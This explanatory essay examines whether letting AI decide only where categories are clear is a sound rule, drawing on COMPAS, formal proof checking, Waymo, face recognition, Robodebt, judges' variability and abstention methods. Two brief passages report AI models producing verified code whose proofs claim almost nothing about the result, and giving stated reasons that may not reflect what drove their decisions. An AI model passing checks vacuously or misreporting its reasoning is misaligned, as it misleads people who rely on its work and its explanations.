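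Clearer definitions would not have helped much. Eviction is much more clearly defined than grit, yet the best models barely predicted either. The researchers lacked information, since much of what determines a teenager's situation happens after age nine. In a follow-up, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

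The Challenge doesn't prove that every life outcome is unpredictable. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and six years is a long time to predict ahead. With far more data, Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on the records of millions of Danes and predicted which people in a test group would die within about four years. Half of the group had died, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the model was right about 78% of the time. That improves on older methods, but death is closely connected to age and illness, which the records contain, so the same approach might not predict evictions. A system that was wrong about one person in five would also be a poor basis for decisions about individuals.

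### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Reoffending tools such as COMPAS face the same unknown future, and their label, a new arrest, is only a proxy for a new crime.

Suppose that 40% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of those who reoffend there, but they arrest only a quarter in the second. The arrest records then show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A tool that predicted these records perfectly would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffended at the same rate, and a test against the records would find no errors.

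In the best-known dispute over COMPAS, journalists reported a racial gap in how often defendants were wrongly flagged, and the tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same chance of reoffending for both groups must have unequal error rates. But the journalists and the company both used arrest records as the standard, so neither calculation can show whether the recorded difference reflects crime or policing.

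In response to the comparison with the two-factor formula, the company, by then called Equivant, also said that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 pieces of information are used to assess people's needs, such as treatment. If so, COMPAS is less wasteful than the comparison suggested, but no more accurate.

A court could choose a different label. Arrests for serious violence probably depend less on where police patrol than arrests for drug possession do, and convictions exclude some people whom police arrested by mistake. But both labels would still cover only what the authorities detected and pursued. A more capable model would not solve this, because as it got better at predicting arrests, it would also reproduce police decisions more closely.

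## How deployed systems perform where the categories are clear

The proposed rule would exclude toxicity filters and emotion detectors but let AI decide wherever the categories are clear. In allowing this, the rule assumes that a clear category makes a system safe to deploy. If so, the safest uses should be in mathematics and software, where a program can check an answer against formal rules without an annotator.

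### Proofs that a program can check

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which are programming languages for stating theorems and writing their proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. It either accepts or rejects the proof, so "valid proof" is about as clear as a category can be. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the kernel will reject it and the model will have to try again.

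Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes applying this method to ordinary software. Programmers often look for bugs with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. Passing shows only that none of the inputs tried caused a crash. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, restated the tests for 123 open-source libraries as mathematical properties. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote proofs of those properties, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

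EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. No amount of testing could try all of those inputs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a computer in which a single-threaded program runs under Linux on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. A real machine that differs from the model might still crash, and the libraries might have bugs that these test programs never reach. A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. For example, an image library could satisfy a no-crash property while returning a blank square for every photograph.

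Mathematics allows a rough comparison between checked and unchecked work by the same AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers relied on.

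None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean. Lean's kernel catches slips such as a wrong sign, provided the faulty step is part of the formal proof. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal in research at this level. Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors that someone noticed within a day.

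### Proving the right statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant to prove. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

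Lean would not accept a proof of that version, so anyone who tried to prove it would probably discover the mistake. Misstatements that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof. OpenAI's Lean code also omits some main results. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never presented the code as complete, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it was.

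Checking a statement takes an expert and sometimes a great deal of reading. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false.

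The problem is worse in software, because programmers seldom write down exactly what a program should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used other researchers' method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write simple programs by way of Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can attach a postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result, which the verifier then has to prove. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition and how many had one that referred to a definition in the task's specification.

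| Set of tasks | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with one tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the verifier accepted nearly every program, but about 95% of the accepted programs contained no claim about the result for it to prove. For those, it had established more basic facts, such as that the program would eventually stop. The last column makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the specification. The middle column doesn't have that weakness.

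A postcondition tied to the specification can still be too weak. For example, the specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would then pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which every verified program had a proof tied to its specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of those programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though the tests can't rule out others.

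Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications and assumptions. That choice was easy for Anthropic because nearly everyone wants software not to crash. Anyone writing a specification for a program that decides who deserves a benefit would have to settle the questions that make the category contested.

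### Robotaxis at a road closure

No kernel can check a decision about the physical world. A driverless car has to judge from its sensors whether an object is a pedestrian or a lane is open, though hardly anyone who could see the road would dispute the answers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does this well on average. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

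Waymo has an interest in that number, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages differ at least partly because they are based on different kinds of crash.

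In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard". Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept driving on city streets.

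"Closed road" is a clear category. A driver who sees a patrol car blocking the lanes knows the road is closed, and a panel of annotators would agree. But closures are uncommon and their layouts vary, so a system gets less practice with them than with ordinary traffic. Crashes at closures also barely affect the average crash rate. If 20 closures had each ended in a crash, they would have added only about 0.07 crashes per million miles over Waymo's 270 million miles.

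If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers by as much on freeways as on other roads, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, because human drivers would replace the cars. But the low overall crash rate may not hold on freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeway service in only five of its 13 operating areas, so much of its mileage probably comes from slower roads.

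California restricted Waymo's operations on freeways, where its system had failed, rather than permitting or forbidding all driving. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. A rule based on how clear the categories are would have given regulators no reason to separate freeways from city streets.

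### Easy questions, asked more than once

Leading language models also score well on average but fail in ways that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

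The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The least consistent model tested scored 18.6%. Given several attempts, the top five succeeded on every group at least once, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably.

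Small error rates add up over many decisions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time and twenty in a row only about 54% of the time. A twenty-step automated process would therefore fail almost half the time, even if every step were a clear question.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, perhaps because a model that misreads an image then reasons from the mistake.

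Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test therefore shows that a leading model can get clear questions wrong, but not how often an ordinary user would see such errors. Clear questions do make testing easier, because anyone can count the mugs. A company can test a model thoroughly on such questions before deploying it, if it includes the unusual cases.

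### A definite identity in a poor photograph

Who appears in a photograph is also a matter of fact, and face recognition software is extremely accurate when the picture is clear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs that search a database for the person in a new photograph. The best program failed on about 4% of searches in 2014 and about 0.2% in 2018. In early 2025 results, the leading program, from the Japanese company NEC, failed on about 0.07% of searches in a database of 12 million people.

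Those results come from good photographs such as police mugshots. William Crumpler, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2020 that one leading program's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people who weren't posing. Newer programs probably make fewer errors on such pictures, but a blurred image may not contain enough detail to distinguish two similar faces.

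In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. Police put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked him out, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match.

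A large database makes false matches more likely. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If police use it to search 10 million licence photographs, about ten strangers will match, and if the culprit isn't in the database, every match will be wrong. Those ten will also be among the people who look most like the culprit, so a witness could easily pick one of them from a line-up. The line-up then adds little independent evidence, although it seems to confirm the match.

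False matches can also be more common for some groups. In 2019, NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched pairs of Asian or Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, though the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate programs.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that facial recognition software used alone would fail to solve a case 95% to 97% of the time. That was an estimate, and solving a case is harder than finding a face in a test database. Still, the gap between his figure and NIST's results gives a rough idea of how much accuracy depends on the image. Abstention could help, since a program can refuse to search with a picture that is too poor. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 by agreeing, among other things, that its police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

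### Robodebt's exact formula

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to work out who had received too much welfare. By law, the benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

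Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. She then works for the other half at 2,000 dollars a fortnight and claims nothing. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100, applying the formula to her average income gives an entitlement of only 50 dollars a fortnight. She therefore appears to owe 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total, although she owes nothing.

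Averaging is harmless when income is steady, but it produces errors for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year. The government asked people to disprove the supposed debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and often relied on the average when they couldn't.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A judge later found the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

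The rule as usually worded would have allowed Robodebt, since income is a number and the formula gives the same answer every time. The legal category, fortnightly income, also had an exact meaning, unlike reoffending or medical need, but the formula calculated something else. Robodebt failed on observability, one of the four properties that people mean by "crisp", because a yearly total fits many different patterns of fortnightly pay.

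A caseworker who had only the yearly total could not have done the calculation correctly either. Better evidence would have helped more than replacing the formula with a person's judgement. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, which provides much of the evidence the scheme lacked. Formulas work well for many tax and fee notices, where the authority already holds the facts the law refers to.

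### Line calls, offsides and fouls

In sport, clear and contested decisions can be compared within the same match. Whether a tennis ball touched the line is a clear question, and most major tournaments now leave it to camera systems that track the ball and calculate where it bounced. In 2008, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans reported an average error of 3.6 millimetres for Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, and criticised broadcasters for showing its estimates as if they were exact. The same year, the psychologist George Mather estimated from players' challenges that line judges could locate a bounce to within about 40 millimetres.

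The cameras are therefore roughly ten times as precise, but a few bounces will be too close for them as well. Their calls are final in tennis, which seems fair because a random error of a few millimetres favours neither player. Other failures can be larger. Wimbledon replaced its line judges in 2025, and within a week someone accidentally switched off part of the system during a Centre Court match. The system missed three calls before anyone noticed, and the umpire had one of the points replayed.

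Offside in football is harder for people to judge, because an official has to watch the passer and the line of defenders at once. Werner Helsen and colleagues examined offside decisions from the 2002 World Cup and found that assistant referees got about a quarter wrong. At the 2022 World Cup, football's governing body, FIFA, used a system that tracked up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, and a sensor in the ball helped to time the pass. A player sprinting at 8 metres a second moves 16 centimetres between readings, so the system has to estimate positions in between, and very close calls remain uncertain.

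Under the offside law, a player in an offside position commits an offence only by getting involved in play, for instance by blocking the goalkeeper's view. FIFA's system measured the player's position, and the referee still judged involvement, which is less clear-cut. Football has in effect divided one rule between a machine and a person, which a ban on AI in the whole domain would not allow.

A correct measurement can still lead to a wrong decision. In a 2023 match between Tottenham and Liverpool, the referee disallowed a goal by Luis Díaz for offside. The video officials established that Díaz had been onside, but they mistakenly thought the referee had given the goal, so they told him his decision was right and the goal stayed disallowed.

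Football referees judge whether a tackle was careless or reckless, and therefore a foul, and they can review some decisions on video. In 2021, Spitz and colleagues reported that, across 2,195 matches, video review raised the accuracy of important decisions, including penalties and red cards, from 92.1% to 98.3%. These percentages aren't comparable with Hawk-Eye's error in millimetres, because for most fouls accuracy is measured against the opinion of other experts. Better cameras can show whether a defender touched the ball, but experts who agree on that may still disagree about whether the tackle was careless.

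Factors unrelated to the tackle, such as crowd noise, also affect referees' judgements of fouls. In 2002, Alan Nevill and colleagues showed 40 qualified referees a video of 47 tackles. The referees who heard the crowd gave 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team than those who watched in silence.

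## When people decide instead, in whole domains or single unclear cases

If a rule keeps AI out of a decision, such as a ruling on an asylum claim or an abusive comment, a person has to make it instead. The rule is an improvement only if people decide better than the system it excludes. In contested domains, people often disagree a great deal.

### The luck of the judge

American immigration judges differ widely in how often they grant asylum. An applicant has to show persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and a single judge decides whether the evidence is good enough. TRAC, a research project that publishes judges' records, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that over six years one judge in San Francisco granted 97.1% of claims and another in the same court granted 4.8%. In New York the highest and lowest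 rates were 92.4% and 2.6%.

Those judges may have heard different kinds of cases. GAO's *Asylum* (2016), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, adjusted for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependants. It estimated that the same representative applicant's chance of asylum would vary between judges by 57 percentage points for people who first applied in court, and by 47 points for those who had applied to the government first. GAO could not adjust for the merits of each claim because the court's data don't describe them.

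*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) points out further problems with such comparisons. People who first apply in court usually know who their judge is before they file, so a judge's reputation may affect who applies. Judges also serve in different years. The gap between the two most extreme judges in a court may be much larger than the gap between a typical pair.

A difference in grant rates can also understate disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of the same claims might agree on every claim or on none. If one judge would grant 40% of a set of claims and another 50%, they disagree on at least 10% of the claims and possibly as many as 90%.

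Federal criminal courts allow a cleaner comparison, because they generally assign cases to judges at random. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covered 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities. It measured how far each judge's sentences were, on average, above or below the minimum in the federal sentencing guidelines. It found that the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges grew from 18.2 percentage points in 2005–2007 to 27.6 in 2011–2017. If the guideline minimum is 100 months, a 27.6-point gap could mean 95 months from one judge and about 67 from the other. Most judges were closer together than that, and the standard deviation within a city averaged 8.3 points in the later period.

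The Supreme Court had made the guidelines advisory in 2005, so judges may have been using their new discretion. The study has no data from before the ruling to test that. The gaps also don't prove that any judge was wrong, since several different sentences can be lawful, though the difference may still matter to a defendant who gets 95 months.

Decisions on disability benefits show similar variation. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that the approval rate for a typical claim on appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. A conference paper with the same main title reports that the variation fell by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, which officials attributed to better quality checks and training. If they were right, an agency can make human decisions more consistent without automating them, though progress was slow.

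### Twenty-one magistrates

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release each defendant on a personal bond or require a secured bond with a cash amount. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a flow chart that reaches a decision after at most five questions about facts such as age and previous warrants. After they set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, simple rules accounted for at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates.

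Each magistrate's rules were different, though. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. They call the second figure close to random guessing, but magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases were therefore probably unusual. The figures are good evidence that magistrates are more consistent with themselves than with each other, but not of how often two magistrates would agree across all cases.

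The main objection to a ban is that many magistrates already decide bail as if they were following a formula. Keeping AI out of bail decisions would leave defendants subject to 21 unwritten formulas, with no choice of which one applies.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than they did, perhaps because it followed their general habits without their lapses. But a consistent tool can still be too harsh. In another comparison in the review, the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool, the PSA, had a higher error rate and more false alarms than judges deciding alone.

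Some well-known evidence that human decisions are arbitrary is also weaker than its reputation. A 2011 study found that parole rulings became less favourable as a session went on and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that a 2011 reply attributed much of this pattern to the order in which cases came up. In that paper's own tests of legal interpretation, people disagreed with each other much more than AI models did, even when the models came from different families and had different prompts.

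### Asking for reasons

Supporters of a ban reply that people can explain themselves. Manchanda and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good decision trees, and the researchers checked a sample of these against hearing records and arrest paperwork. They found an explanation for every decision in the sample, and a formula could not have detected any of them. Some of the data were wrong, some defendants had charges in other counties that the dataset left out, and in some cases the magistrate mentioned details that were not in any database.

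However, the records contained explanations only for the exceptions, not for why magistrates' ordinary habits differed so much. The researchers estimated that one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If asked about a particular 22-year-old, the two could probably give equally sensible reasons for opposite decisions.

The reason given for a decision also may not be what caused it. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs showed that language models have this problem too. The stronger argument for having people decide is that a magistrate can ask about a missing fact during the hearing and act on the answer.

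### Errors that repeat

Another reply is that a widely used model repeats the same mistakes everywhere, whereas people's mistakes vary. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, 20% of good applicants get no offers. The total number of wrong rejections is unchanged, but they all fall on the same people. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made a similar argument in 2022. They objected less to arbitrary decisions themselves than to systems that shut the same people out of many opportunities.

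This advantage depends on having more than one chance. A job applicant can try another employer, but an asylum seeker gets one judge and perhaps an appeal, so independence mostly makes the outcome depend on which judge is assigned. Courts could make better use of independence by appointing panels. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time, whereas three copies of one equally accurate model would still be right 80% of the time.

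People who work for the same institution aren't fully independent either, and their decisions can shift in the same direction. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, although they had granted more than half a few years earlier. In two years, 279 judges had resigned or lost their jobs, about 38% of those serving at the end of September 2024. New appointments don't fully explain the rise, because three quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026 denied a larger share than they had in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. The mix of cases may have changed, and TRAC notes that government policy also affects a judge's denial rate.

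The change probably also made the judges agree more often, simply because nearly every decision was a denial. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a system decides well, whether people or programs make the decisions.

Judgments from several models may not be very independent of each other. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label the themes of 200 quotations from discussions of Covid-19 vaccination. The models' labels matched each other better (average F1 of 0.62) than they matched the majority verdicts of five crowd workers (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama). The two models may share some errors. But people found the task hard, so the majority verdicts are noisy too, and that alone could lower the models' scores. The audits of moderation services found large differences between suppliers, so models don't always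 agree.

A repeated error can at least be corrected everywhere at once. After the Australian government conceded that Robodebt's averaging was invalid, it could no longer defend any debt that relied on averaging. A single ruling, by contrast, cannot fix the habits of 700 immigration judges. But Robodebt ran for four years before that concession, and an error that everyone makes is harder to notice because no dissenting decision exists to compare it with.

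### When a system should refer a case

The most permissive version of the rule tries to get the best of both by letting AI decide most cases and abstain from the unclear ones. The standard rule for when to abstain comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1 and a referral to a person cost $d$. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, deciding costs $1-p$ on average and referring costs $d$. The system should therefore decide only when

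$$1-p \le d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge 1-d$$

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, $d$ is 0.2, and the system decides only when it is at least 80% confident.

Suppose a filter judges 1,000 comments. It is 98% confident about 600 of them, 90% confident about 200, 75% confident about 100 and 55% confident about 100, and it is right as often as those figures imply. The table shows the results of different thresholds when $d$ is 0.2.

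| Minimum confidence to decide | Comments decided | Errors | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 102 | 10.2% | 102 |
| 60% | 900 | 57 | 6.3% | 77 |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 72 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 92 |

A higher threshold always leaves fewer errors here but more work for people. The total cost is lowest at 80%, as Chow's rule predicts. A platform that cared more about errors would have a lower $d$ and a higher threshold.

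The penalty for a referral, $d$, has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. If the time counts for 0.05 and the reviewer would be wrong 15% of the time, $d$ is 0.2. If informed people divide evenly on a comment, a reviewer's verdict will match a randomly chosen person's only half the time, so $d$ is at least 0.5. A system answering a yes-or-no question can do equally well by guessing, so the referral takes somebody's time without improving accuracy.

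Chow's rule therefore gives no reason to refer the most contested cases to a single reviewer who knows no more than the system does. Referral may still be justified if the reviewer can find out who wrote the comment, or if the people affected are entitled to a human decision, as some laws provide.

### Sure of a disputed case

Chow's rule also assumes that the system's confidence measures the right thing. A developer might have many comments like the earlier example, which 60 people in 100 call toxic. If panels of three label them, the majority says "toxic" about 65% of the time, so an accurate model should be about 65% confident and would refer the comment. If the developer pays for panels of 101, the majority says "toxic" about 98% of the time, and the model learns to be 98% confident. The model is right about the majority, but 40% of people still disagree, so better majority labels have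 made it worse at recognising a contested case.

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, report more encouraging results from three datasets of offensive language. Models trained only on one combined label per text still tended to be less confident where annotators disagreed, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. With correlations of that size, relying on confidence would miss many disputed texts. The study also defined confidence unusually, as the probability a model gave to the combined label during training. If that label was "toxic" and the model gave it a probability of 5%, this counted as low confidence. A deployed filter would treat the same output as 95% confidence that the comment was acceptable and would decide the case without referring it to a person.

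A developer can instead train a model on how annotators split. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, did this in two stages with small versions of the open models Qwen and Llama. The first stage put more weight on learning the label when annotators agreed about a text, and more on learning to explain why people might disagree when they didn't. The second rewarded the models for good explanations and for confidence that matched the annotators' split.

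After ordinary training on majority labels, Qwen's probabilities on a set of offensive posts differed from the share of annotators who chose each label by an average of 20 percentage points. The new method reduced this gap to 16 points. For Llama on sarcasm, it reduced the gap from 31 points to 13. Accuracy against the majority label rose slightly in both cases.

The target was rough because only about five people labelled each text, and a 3–2 vote could come from a population that is nearly unanimous or one that leans the other way. The scores also measure how closely confidence follows disagreement, which doesn't show that a filter would refer the right posts. A simpler method is to run several models and look for texts where their answers differ, since Nakamura and colleagues found that this happens most often on texts that also divide people.

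### Retraining the same model

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured a different kind of uncertainty. They trained the same type of model 101 times, each time on a random resample of the same data, and checked whether the resulting models agreed about each person. If $B_0$ models give one answer and $B_1$ give the other, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

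$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

where $B$ is the total number of models. A score of 1 means that all of them agree, and an even split gives about 0.5.

On the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, which means that at most 82 of the 101 models agreed about them. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so whether a model predicted that they would reoffend was practically a coin toss that depended on which records happened to be in its training sample. A court that bought one of the models would never see this, because a single model always gives the same answer for the same defendant. Machine decisions can therefore be arbitrary too, which weakens the objection that a ban merely preserves human arbitrariness.

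Cooper and colleagues then built a system that abstained when self-consistency was below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree before it would decide. They tested it on Old Adult, a standard dataset for predicting from census records whether someone has a high income. A single model was wrong about 17% of the time. The new system was wrong on 8% of the cases it decided, while the error rate on those it refused was close to 40%, so it was clearly refusing the right cases. On COMPAS, though, the same threshold would leave almost half of the defendants to the magistrates.

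Averaging groups of models before checking whether they agreed reduced refusals, but this version was wrong on 14% of the Old Adult cases it decided. Averaging removes much of the random variation that comes from the training sample, but it adds no information about the people in that sample.

Self-consistency also doesn't measure whether the label is the right one. All 101 models might predict that a defendant will be arrested again because police patrol his street heavily. A system of this kind can find cases where the data don't determine the prediction, but not cases where people dispute the category.

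### Who gets referred

Even when abstention improves average accuracy, some groups may benefit much less than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment.

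Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deciding half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst group. The model was often most confident about that group when it was wrong, so abstaining removed more of its correct answers than of its mistakes. Hair colour is not very contested, so this problem can arise with categories that the proposed rule would permit.

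Jones and colleagues picked datasets where they expected trouble, and models trained to be equally accurate across groups did much better. But that training requires developers to know which group each example belongs to, and they often don't. Cooper and colleagues compared demographic groups on common benchmarks and rarely found large differences in how often their system abstained, though it abstained on more men than women in the Old Adult dataset.

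Being referred to a person can itself be a disadvantage if it means a longer wait. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that models tend to be least certain about groups with little data, so members of those groups may wait more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the larger groups that a small subgroup belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Abstention could also hide discrimination. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions might deliberately defer people they would rather not serve. For example, a lender could leave unwelcome applicants under review for months without rejecting them.

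### How machines change the reviewers

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as someone whose error rate stays the same whatever the machine does. Two experiments give reasons to doubt that.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines which cases AI systems refer to people. In a set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three systems set to refer about 10% of cases referred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This caution is sensible, but it gives reviewers a very different mix of cases from the one in the hospital.

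They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more balanced mix. Follow-up analyses suggested that they expected a more even split and began to doubt their own answers, as students do when the answer to five questions in a row is "C". The participants needed no expertise, and a radiologist who knew what mix to expect might not have this problem. But the experiment shows that a company can't assume its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases will hold for the referred ones.

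Schroeder and colleagues tested the milder version of the rule, in which AI suggests an answer and a person decides. Their experiment had 410 annotators and mostly used the vaccination quotations. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people on each quotation chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. People did not work faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

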